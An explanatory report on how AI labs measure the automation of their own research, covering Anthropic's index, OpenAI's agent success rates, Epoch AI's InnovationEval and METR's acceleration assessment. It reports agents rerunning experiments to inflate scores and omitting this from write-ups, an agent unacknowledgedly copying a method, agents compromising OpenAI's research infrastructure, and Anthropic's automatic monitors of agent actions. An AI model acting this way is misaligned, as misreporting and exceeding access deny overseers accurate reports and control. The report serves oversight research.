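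One measure is the capital share, which Chan and colleagues define as spending on computing power as a percentage of all AI R&D spending. If companies replace researchers' work with agents, their spending on chips should rise relative to salaries. A company could calculate the capital share from its accounts, but it would have to decide how to count chips that it uses for several years or shares between research and serving customers.

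The capital share can also change for other reasons. A company that spends $600 million a year on computing power and $300 million on research staff has a capital share of 67%. If it moves a third of its staff budget to agents, the share rises to 78%. If it keeps all its staff and doubles its computing budget for a bigger training run, the share rises to 80%, even though AI has taken over no work. If competition for researchers doubles their pay, the share falls to 50%, no matter how much work AI does.

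Chan and colleagues also propose a breakdown of how the company uses its computing power as a metric. This would help distinguish these cases, because it would list agents and training runs separately. Anthropic has published one part of such a breakdown, reporting that about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D went to safety research in a sample week in July 2026. According to IT之家, this estimate is conservative because Anthropic did not count work that improves both safety and capabilities.

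The other measure is how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI software to classify what is on a researcher's screen. The software would separate research activities, such as writing code, designing experiments and analysing results, from work with AI, such as instructing agents and reviewing their output. A company would report the average and median time spent on each activity. A large shift from doing research to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation. The data would also show how much time people spend on oversight.

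Time records would also show how much of their time researchers now spend on code, which Kwa could only infer. But records that begin now can't show how much time coding took before AI, which matters far more for his estimate.

If a researcher who used to write code for twenty hours a week now spends those hours directing agents, time records would look the same whether the researcher produced five times as much as before or no more. They would also miss ideas that come to people on a walk and the extra concentration it may take to check an agent's work. Researchers may spend their time differently simply because the company has changed its priorities. Employees may object to software that monitors their screens, so Chan and colleagues expect privacy to be one of the main obstacles.

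Their other metrics need to be interpreted with the same care. Companies already keep the records needed to count researchers, but tracking defects in AI's work would take a lot of effort.

| Metric | What a change could show | Data needed | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | A fall may mean that AI has taken over some of their work | Staff records by team and seniority | AI can make people more valuable until it replaces them, so companies may hire more |
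| AI in high-stakes decisions | AI may increasingly shape choices such as which training runs to launch | A survey each time someone approves such a decision | Researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputation |
| Permission lists | Agents may be free to do more without human approval | Each team's list of what agents may do | A permission doesn't show how often agents use it |
| Defects in AI's work | A rise may mean that review is no longer catching enough mistakes | Records of who checked each piece of work and what went wrong later | Reviewers may be worse at spotting AI's mistakes than human ones |

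Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring as agents did more work. This is consistent with agents automating junior work, but it doesn't show how much more research the company gets done.

The automation scale rates work as AL4 if a person supervises it and approves the result, and as AL5 if hardly anyone does. But about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and if a busy engineer approves their work without reading it, a task rated AL4 is in practice close to AL5. Permission lists and defect records could help with this weakness in the scale.

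Much of the monitoring at Anthropic is automatic. One system checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions that Anthropic analysed in August. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so these numbers don't measure how often people catch ordinary research mistakes. The defect records would add that information.

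### Claude as its own judge

Claude both researched the tasks and rated them. Using a separate copy of Claude as the evaluator can catch careless mistakes, but it offers little protection against a bias that both copies share. Many of the work records may also come from agents, which can exaggerate. A rater who saw only Mythos Preview's own record of its 160 extra experiments might have credited the model with leading useful research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work.

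Even an evaluator with no bias towards AI could overstate the share of work at AL4. Suppose 21% of the work is really at AL4 and 69% at AL3, and the evaluator confuses the two levels one time in ten. It misclassifies about 2% of all work as AL3 and about 7% as AL4, so it reports 26% at AL4. The second error is larger only because more of the work is at AL3.

The February figure is somewhat reassuring, because if much of the work was already at AL3 by then, an evaluator that wrongly promoted a tenth of it would have reported far more than 1% at AL4. But the error rate may have changed since, for example because newer agents write more convincing records. Anthropic could also bias the trend by switching to a new version of Claude as evaluator, unless it re-rated the earlier months with that version.

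Engineers who know the work could easily check Claude's scores by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing those scores. If they estimated a 26% share, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points with 100 tasks and about four with 400. People also misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR's first trial showed, but remembering who did a task should be easier than guessing how long it would have taken without AI. Success rates on set research tasks, which OpenAI publishes, partly avoid this problem because a task can have a pass mark that doesn't depend on who led the work.

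### Publication and outside checks

Anthropic says it publishes these numbers to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". It argues that AI systems that speed up their own development may become harder to understand and control, and that society should have a chance to decide how to respond. It also wants other companies to report similar measurements regularly, using a public method so that people can compare the results over time and perhaps between companies.

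To compare their shares, companies would have to agree on more than a common scale. Two companies could both use AL0 to AL5 and still get very different shares because one counts tasks and the other counts hours, or because one divides its engineering work more finely. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and, according to Campbell, believes any leading AI company could reproduce it with its own data and have third parties validate the result.

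OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* has since argued for a different common measure, which is how well each company's models predict the next piece of text in material they haven't seen, before any further training for particular uses. On OpenAI's main test set, prediction error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the company's latest models. This measure requires no judgement about who led a task. But the error also falls when a company uses more chips or better data, so it tracks the pace of progress without showing how much of that progress comes from AI. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text for their results to be comparable.

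Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor metrics such as its own index. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises them access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk teams have. These evaluators could answer the questions about weighting and human checks, and could rate a sample of tasks themselves.

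The public may still have to take AI companies' word for much of what they report about AI's share of their research work. When METR assessed the pace of AI research at Anthropic in October 2026, the company had the right to redact anything not already public. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

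## Research tasks that agents finish on their own

OpenAI counts how often its agents finish the tasks its researchers give them. In October 2026, agents needed no human intervention to complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is good evidence that agents have become more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but it covers only work they chose to delegate. Agents did much worse when outsiders gave them a whole research project.

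### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI first described its method in September 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026). It also announced there that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions.

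The success rates come from ordinary work, in four steps:

1. Researchers give coding agents real tasks.
2. OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person, and uses that time as a stand-in for difficulty.
3. An AI agent acting as a classifier judges whether the task succeeded.
4. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of 18 November, has the subtitle "The jagged frontier" and gives newer rates.

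| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates count only tasks that agents finished without help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) says that OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports don't form a single series.

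Leaving out uncertain outcomes could inflate the reported success rates. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the classifier finds a clear outcome for only 50 of them. If agents succeeded at 23 of those, the reported rate is 46%. If they succeeded at only 10 of the other 50, the true rate is 33%. The size of this error depends on how many tasks OpenAI left out and why their outcomes were unclear.

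The human times are also estimates. Epoch AI used a similar approach on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asking language models how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken on each merged pull request by 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' days contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

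Even an accurate success rate doesn't show how much time an agent saves. Let T be the time a person needs for a task, p the agent's chance of success, and c the time the person spends instructing the agent and checking its work. If the person does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the average time per task is

c + (1 − p) × T

For a three-hour task with p = 0.46 and half an hour of instructing and checking, this comes to 2.1 hours, a task speedup of about 1.4. If instructing and checking take an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, and the person would have been slightly faster without the agent. Checking can easily take that long. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that agents at OpenAI appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

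### Which tasks agents finish

The rates vary greatly by type of work. The table below covers August to mid-October 2026. Its figures for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Type of work | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
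| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication, all tasks | 69% |
| Analysis, all tasks | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code is the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users.

A research project needs many of these steps to go right. If an agent had to launch a training run, monitor it and analyse the results, and its failures were independent, it would complete all three steps only 16% of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58). When people work alongside the agent, a failed launch delays the project but doesn't end it.

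Changes in how people at OpenAI ask for help support the high rate for technical questions, and this evidence doesn't depend on an AI classifier. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong noticed lower attendance in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people.

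People still do most of the thinking about what to research. High-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote in the September data. For the November report, OpenAI also asked researchers where the core ideas behind two recent models came from. Staff who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every core idea, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

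### A changing mix of tasks

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise since March can't be attributed to better models alone. Suppose agents' success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on tasks that involve serving code. If monitoring grows from a fifth of these tasks in March to half in October, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52%, although the agents haven't improved at either kind of work.

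Something like this may well have happened. OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found that technical help and monitoring grew especially fast between January and August. Agents also succeed most often at these two kinds of work. But the growth figures cover all agent output, and we don't know how much of the growth was in tasks of two to eight hours.

The mix can also change in the other direction, because as people come to trust agents, they give them harder work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed how people inside and outside OpenAI use Codex. The share of individual users who had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. If OpenAI's researchers also chose harder tasks within each length band, the rise from 23% to 46% understates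 how much the agents improved.

The agents' working conditions also changed. In July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, which may have made some tasks harder for agents.

OpenAI could separate some of these effects by calculating October's success rate with March's mix of task types. A better test would be to give the newest model the March tasks that can still be recreated.

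### Why spending is not output

Agent use has grown much faster than success rates. OpenAI reports daily use per researcher in dollars, at the list prices outside customers pay.

| Daily agent use | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

"Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

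OpenAI also measures how long agents run, counting eight hours as one agent-workday. In October, agents ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. That is equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock for every researcher. The September report gave a mid-August figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per day of human work. On that basis, the October figure is about 8 for someone who works five days a week.

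All these figures measure inputs. An agent that spends all night on a dead end runs as long, and may cost as much, as one that spends the night finding a serious bug. Spending can also rise because researchers switch to more expensive models, or because changes to a model or the software around it make it use more text for the same job. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025. That increase far exceeds even the highest estimates of how much more research people get done.

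The number of experiments is closer to a measure of output. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's computing power had also grown substantially, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments were due to agents.

### What staff would give up to keep their agents

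Spending on agents would be a better measure of their value if researchers had to give up something else to pay for them. OpenAI therefore asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power.

The headcount answer implies a value for the agents. If a team does equally well with agents and 60% of its people as it would with all its people and no agents, each person must be getting more done:

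gain in labour = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67

Computing power doesn't appear in this formula because the team has the same amount in both cases. The calculation assumes that everyone contributes equally and that labour grows in proportion to headcount. A team that let its least productive members go first would lose less than 40% of its labour, so the gain would be smaller than 1.67. A smaller team also spends less time coordinating, which also lowers the gain. If doubling a team's size produced only about 1.6 times as much labour, the gain would be about 1.43.

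It is also hard to know what the respondents had in mind. Some may have imagined falling back on last year's agents, in which case 1.67 leaves out the value of those older agents. Three months is short enough for a team to work from existing plans and postpone work that needs more people. The trade was hypothetical, so nobody had to choose which colleagues would leave, and the respondents had probably never been in either of the situations they were comparing.

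The answer about computing power allows a rough check. In the formula R = L^a × C^(1−a), a team that keeps its agents but loses 30% of its computing power is as well off as a team without agents if

1.67^a × 0.7^(1−a) = 1

This gives a value of about 0.41 for a, which is within the range that Redwood Research considers plausible. Agents would then increase research output by a factor of 1.67^0.41, or about 1.23. So the two median answers are at least compatible, and together they suggest a much smaller gain in research output than one might expect from the spending figures.

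Another OpenAI poll suggests a larger gain. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. If that engineer worked full time and contributed as much as another researcher, the newest model would more than double what a researcher gets done. The gain may be smaller, because an engineer may contribute less than a researcher, takes time to manage and isn't available at all hours.

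### Whole research projects

OpenAI's rates are for separate tasks that people chose and defined. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI gave agents an entire project. The agents had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training, implement it, run experiments and decide when to stop. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, developed by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

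Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip). Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, and excluding improvements that broke the spirit of the task, it achieved only 15%. If SDPO raised a test score from 50 to 60, 15% of that gain would raise it to 51.5. This improvement seems to have come from copying older methods.

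Both agents also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. The transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up. OpenAI's success rates could be too high if its classifier accepts similar claims from agents in everyday work.

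Agents that knew about SDPO still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later, and the paper was probably in their training data. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 gave up on rebuilding it after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

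One project isn't enough to estimate how often agents would succeed at research in general. InnovationEval is also a hard test, because it compares agents with a human project that worked well enough to publish. Most human researchers with the same budget might also fail to invent something as good as SDPO. Epoch AI could check this by giving human researchers the same task.

Successors to the tested models have also come out since. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (*Our latest work*). But Owen and Bye believe that recent models score far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title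 on METR's tests of public models.

### Real work and benchmark horizons

METR's time horizon suggests that agents can handle much longer tasks than the company data suggest. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the two and concludes that forecasters should stop relying on METR's benchmark.

Naam estimates agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests and for tools that didn't work. He gets about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. Extrapolating from newer models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives horizons of roughly six to nine hours, or 41 times the estimate from Google's data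 and 33 times the estimate from OpenAI's.

He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is widening at Google too.

Differences in the human workers' expertise probably explain part of the gap. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates are for people who know the code well, correcting for this could reduce the gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to as little as three- or fourfold.

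The apparent slow growth depends heavily on the 80% threshold. METR's logistic curve relates the success rate p to the task length t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log(t)

Two success rates are enough to calculate a and b. Placing OpenAI's published rates at the geometric midpoints of their bands, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
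| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, while the horizon at 80% barely changed. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks used here. But the difference makes sense, because agents fail some real tasks for reasons unrelated to length. If an agent fails one task in ten because nobody could tell what the researcher wanted, it has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusts for such failures and finds that his conclusions hardly change, though it is uncertain how large the adjustment should be.

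Naam is still right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to what agents can do alone at work. OpenAI's October horizon was just over two hours even at 50% success, while Mythos Preview's horizon on METR's benchmark is four hours at 80%.

Naam's comparison is a good argument against expecting agents to run long projects alone very soon, but we can learn little from it about how much agents already speed up the people who use them. The post *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that, for now, people and AI speed up research most by combining their strengths so that researchers get feedback sooner. A researcher who can test an idea today instead of next week benefits even if the agent could never have run the project alone. At OpenAI, agents have cut the time to try out experimental tools from several days to one day, according to TechRadar.

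### OpenAI's own capability trend

If agents are speeding up OpenAI's research a lot, its models should eventually start improving faster. The company calculated its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using public benchmarks and some it developed itself. On this index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the best models across all companies have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024.

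Dividing the two gives a progress multiplier of about 1.17, but the indices use different benchmarks and cover different periods. The difference between them could come entirely from the choice of tests. Most of the elevenfold rise in agent running time also happened after May 2026, too recently to have had much effect on finished models. METR (2026) notes that even a clear acceleration would not show how much of it was due to AI. OpenAI's extra computing power alone could explain a 17% increase.

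## METR's assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic

If agents make research at an AI company much faster, its models should also improve faster. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic in autumn 2026, using the company's internal data. In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. The evidence for the faster pace is stronger than the evidence for its cause, at least in the public version of the assessment.

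### Access, interviews and redactions

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees on a wide range of topics, which were fixed in advance and excluded the most sensitive ones. METR also received internal data. The blogger thezvi lists the data from METR's text in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The right-hand column below adds what each kind of data can help establish.

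| Data METR saw | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores for unreleased models | Whether the models are improving faster |
| Training compute in many areas | Whether bigger training runs explain the change |
| Headcount, and which employees progress came from | Whether more or better staff explain it |
| Efficiency of training methods over time | Whether software has improved faster |
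| Staff surveys, code counts, spending on agents | How much AI helps people |
| Internal documents on autonomous research | How much AI contributes without people |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR worked with benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied, along with some sample tasks. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believes, know more than anyone else there about measuring acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. Outsiders could easily misread internal data without such help, but the help also gave Anthropic some influence over the result.

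METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

Anthropic exercised its right to redact METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages, and removed most of the strongest evidence from the public version. METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. If everything had been published, other researchers could have argued for their own interpretations. That might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

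Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on the day the assessment appeared. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision but says the company is still weighing the pros and cons.

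The worry about a roadmap is reasonable for descriptions of research methods but less convincing for figures that would show only how much of the gain came from AI. Outsiders can't tell which of the two reasons explains a given redaction, and a company about to sell shares to the public has plenty of commercial secrets. Anthropic could reduce the problem without publishing anything more by letting a second group of researchers read the full report in confidence and say whether they agree with METR.

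### A steeper line

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If models improve steadily, their scores plotted against time form a roughly straight line, and its slope is the number of points gained per year. METR compared the slopes before and after October 2025. In outline, such a comparison looks like this:

score = α + β × t + δ × d + error

Here t is the model's date in years, and d is the number of years from October 2025 to that date, or 0 for earlier models. The slope is β before October 2025 and β + δ afterwards, so the progress multiplier is (β + δ)/β.

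METR estimated this multiplier at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gained about as much on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years, which implies a similar multiplier of about 2.

The table translates METR's estimates into points, on the illustrative assumption that the models gained 15 points a year before October 2025.

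| Estimate | Progress multiplier | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 28.5 (22.5 to 42) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 16.5 to 43.5 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 21 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | 30 (19.5 to 45) |

The unreleased models include three codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Without such models, thezvi argues, one could explain the public record as a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, with the pace otherwise unchanged.

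A one-time jump in capability can look the same as a lasting increase in pace for a while. If Anthropic's models gained their usual 15 points in a year plus a one-off 13.5 from Mythos Preview, the total would be 28.5, the same as if the pace had risen 1.9-fold. The two cases would differ the following year, when the models would gain 15 points after a one-off jump but 28.5 at the faster pace. The newest unreleased models provide early evidence that the faster pace continued after the jump, but this evidence covers only a few months and outsiders can't test the models.

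### How much the estimate depends on METR's choices

The estimates range from 1.1, which would mean hardly any change, to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within its main analysis, so its overall judgement of 1.3 to 3 is a better guide. That judgement also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

METR thinks it may have overestimated the acceleration, partly because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline raises the multiplier even if the recent pace is measured perfectly. If the models normally gain 20 points a year, but gained only 15 a year before October 2025 because of bad luck or poor decisions, then a recent pace of 28.5 points a year is 1.9 times the measured baseline but only 1.4 times the normal pace.

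The estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers' models are included, which makes this concern more serious. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates how much it has sped up. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case those companies' scores are a poor standard for judging Anthropic's progress. A third possibility is that Anthropic did accelerate more than its competitors, since the combined estimate mixes companies that may have changed pace at different times.

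The choice of October 2025 is also a difficulty because METR began its work ten months later, when most of the scores already existed. People who look at an uneven series before deciding where to split it can easily mistake noise for a bend. If someone ran independent tests on ten dates, each with a 5% chance of showing a false bend, the chance of at least one false bend would be about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. October 2025 is a natural place to split the data because it is a year before the assessment ended, so someone could choose it without searching for the largest change. Scores from models trained after October 2026 would be a fairer test, because nobody could have used them to choose the date.

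The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Companies can train models especially well on such tasks because a computer can reward each correct answer, so scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness on vaguer work. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks".

METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. It saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and a twelve-month average partly hides a late increase. It also found evidence that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The concern about easily checked tasks suggests instead that METR may have overestimated the acceleration, and there is too little public evidence to say which matters more.

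After seeing the internal data, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, though METR's staff still disagreed among themselves. They had reason to expect a smaller change. Research gets harder as it goes on, and much of the progress in AI has come from larger training runs, so a marked acceleration would normally require a large increase in some other input. Because the result ran against their expectations, it is less likely that they chose an analysis to confirm what they already thought.

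### How much of the change is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic may have used more compute every year, but if its compute grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, that growth contributed about equally to progress in both periods.

By the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a gain of about 15 points on Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic's training compute tripled each year, that would add about 7 points a year. By a rough calculation, getting another 13.5 points on top of that from compute alone would have required a 24-fold increase in training compute in one year, which METR would almost certainly have noticed in the company's records.

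Other causes are harder to exclude. Anthropic might have hired better researchers, bought more computing power for experiments, or found an unusually good training method. METR thinks such causes played a large part in late 2025. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the public version of METR's report leaves out the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

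The 80% applies only to the extra progress. With the same illustrative baseline, the calculation takes four steps:

1. Before October 2025, the models gained 15 points a year.
2. At 1.9 times that pace, they gain 28.5, which is 13.5 more.
3. AI accounts for 80% of the extra 13.5 points, or 10.8.
4. With AI as the only change, the pace would have risen from 15 to 25.8 points, so the AI-attributable multiplier is 25.8 ÷ 15, or about 1.7.

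The baseline cancels out, so the number of points doesn't affect the result. If M is the progress multiplier and s is the share of the acceleration due to AI, the AI-attributable multiplier is 1 + s × (M − 1).

| Progress multiplier | If AI caused half the acceleration | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

METR says a majority of the acceleration is probably due to AI, so the column for one half shows roughly the lowest values compatible with that claim. METR's uncertainty about the pace affects the result more than its uncertainty about the cause. With a multiplier of 1.9, increasing AI's share from half to 80% raises the result from 1.45 to 1.72, whereas with AI's share at 80%, increasing the multiplier from 1.3 to 3 raises it from 1.24 to 2.60.

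Also, the 1.9 is an average since October 2025, but the 80% refers to the end of that period. If AI's share was small at first and averaged 60%, AI alone would have produced a multiplier of about 1.5 for the year.

Even with perfect data, a single percentage might not describe AI's contribution well, because causes can reinforce each other. Suppose AI alone would have raised progress from 15 to 22.5 points, and better staff alone would have raised it to 19. If the two effects multiply, progress rises to 28.5 points. AI then adds 7.5 points to progress at a company that hasn't improved its staff, but 9.5 at one that has. AI therefore accounts for 56% or 70% of the total 13.5-point increase, depending on which company we start from.

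Anthropic employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and much less by working on its own. METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

### How much faster the staff would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works backwards from the pace of progress to the gain in labour:

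1. Progress comes from better software and from larger training runs. If only software speeds up, it has to improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and allows for 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
2. Better software comes from labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in software, which gives a range of 4 to 9.
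3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra ends up with a gain of perhaps 10 by October 2026.

For the first step, suppose that software accounts for 10 of the old 15 points a year and larger training runs for 5. To reach 30 points with the same growth in compute, software has to contribute 25, which is 2.5 times as much. If software accounts for only half of the old 15 points, its contribution has to triple.

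The third step has a large effect. Suppose that research input had to double every year to maintain the old pace, and that new staff and chips supplied that doubling. At twice the pace, ideas get harder to find twice as fast, so research input has to quadruple every year, and AI has to supply the second doubling. If labour and experiments matter equally, the gain in labour from AI then has to double every six months. For example, a sixfold gain would have to become twelvefold in half a year to keep progress at the doubled pace.

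Like Redwood Research, Cotra means a gain as valuable as everyone doing everything ten times faster, which is worth much more than having ten times as many staff.

Cotra finds that her estimate fits surprisingly well with informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff put their gain at about twelvefold. According to The Indian Express, that was double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But the agreement is weak evidence, because her estimate comes from METR's doubling and could easily be half or twice as large with slightly different assumptions.

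METR considers the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People answered them on Slack with little effort, and a gain for individuals is different from a gain for the whole company. Under Redwood Research's formula, a true twelvefold gain in labour would make progress about 2.9 times as fast, but Anthropic's own conversion implies only 1.6 times. METR's estimate lies between the two, so the polls fit it, but they would also have fit a much smaller or larger acceleration.

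### Anthropic's earlier estimates

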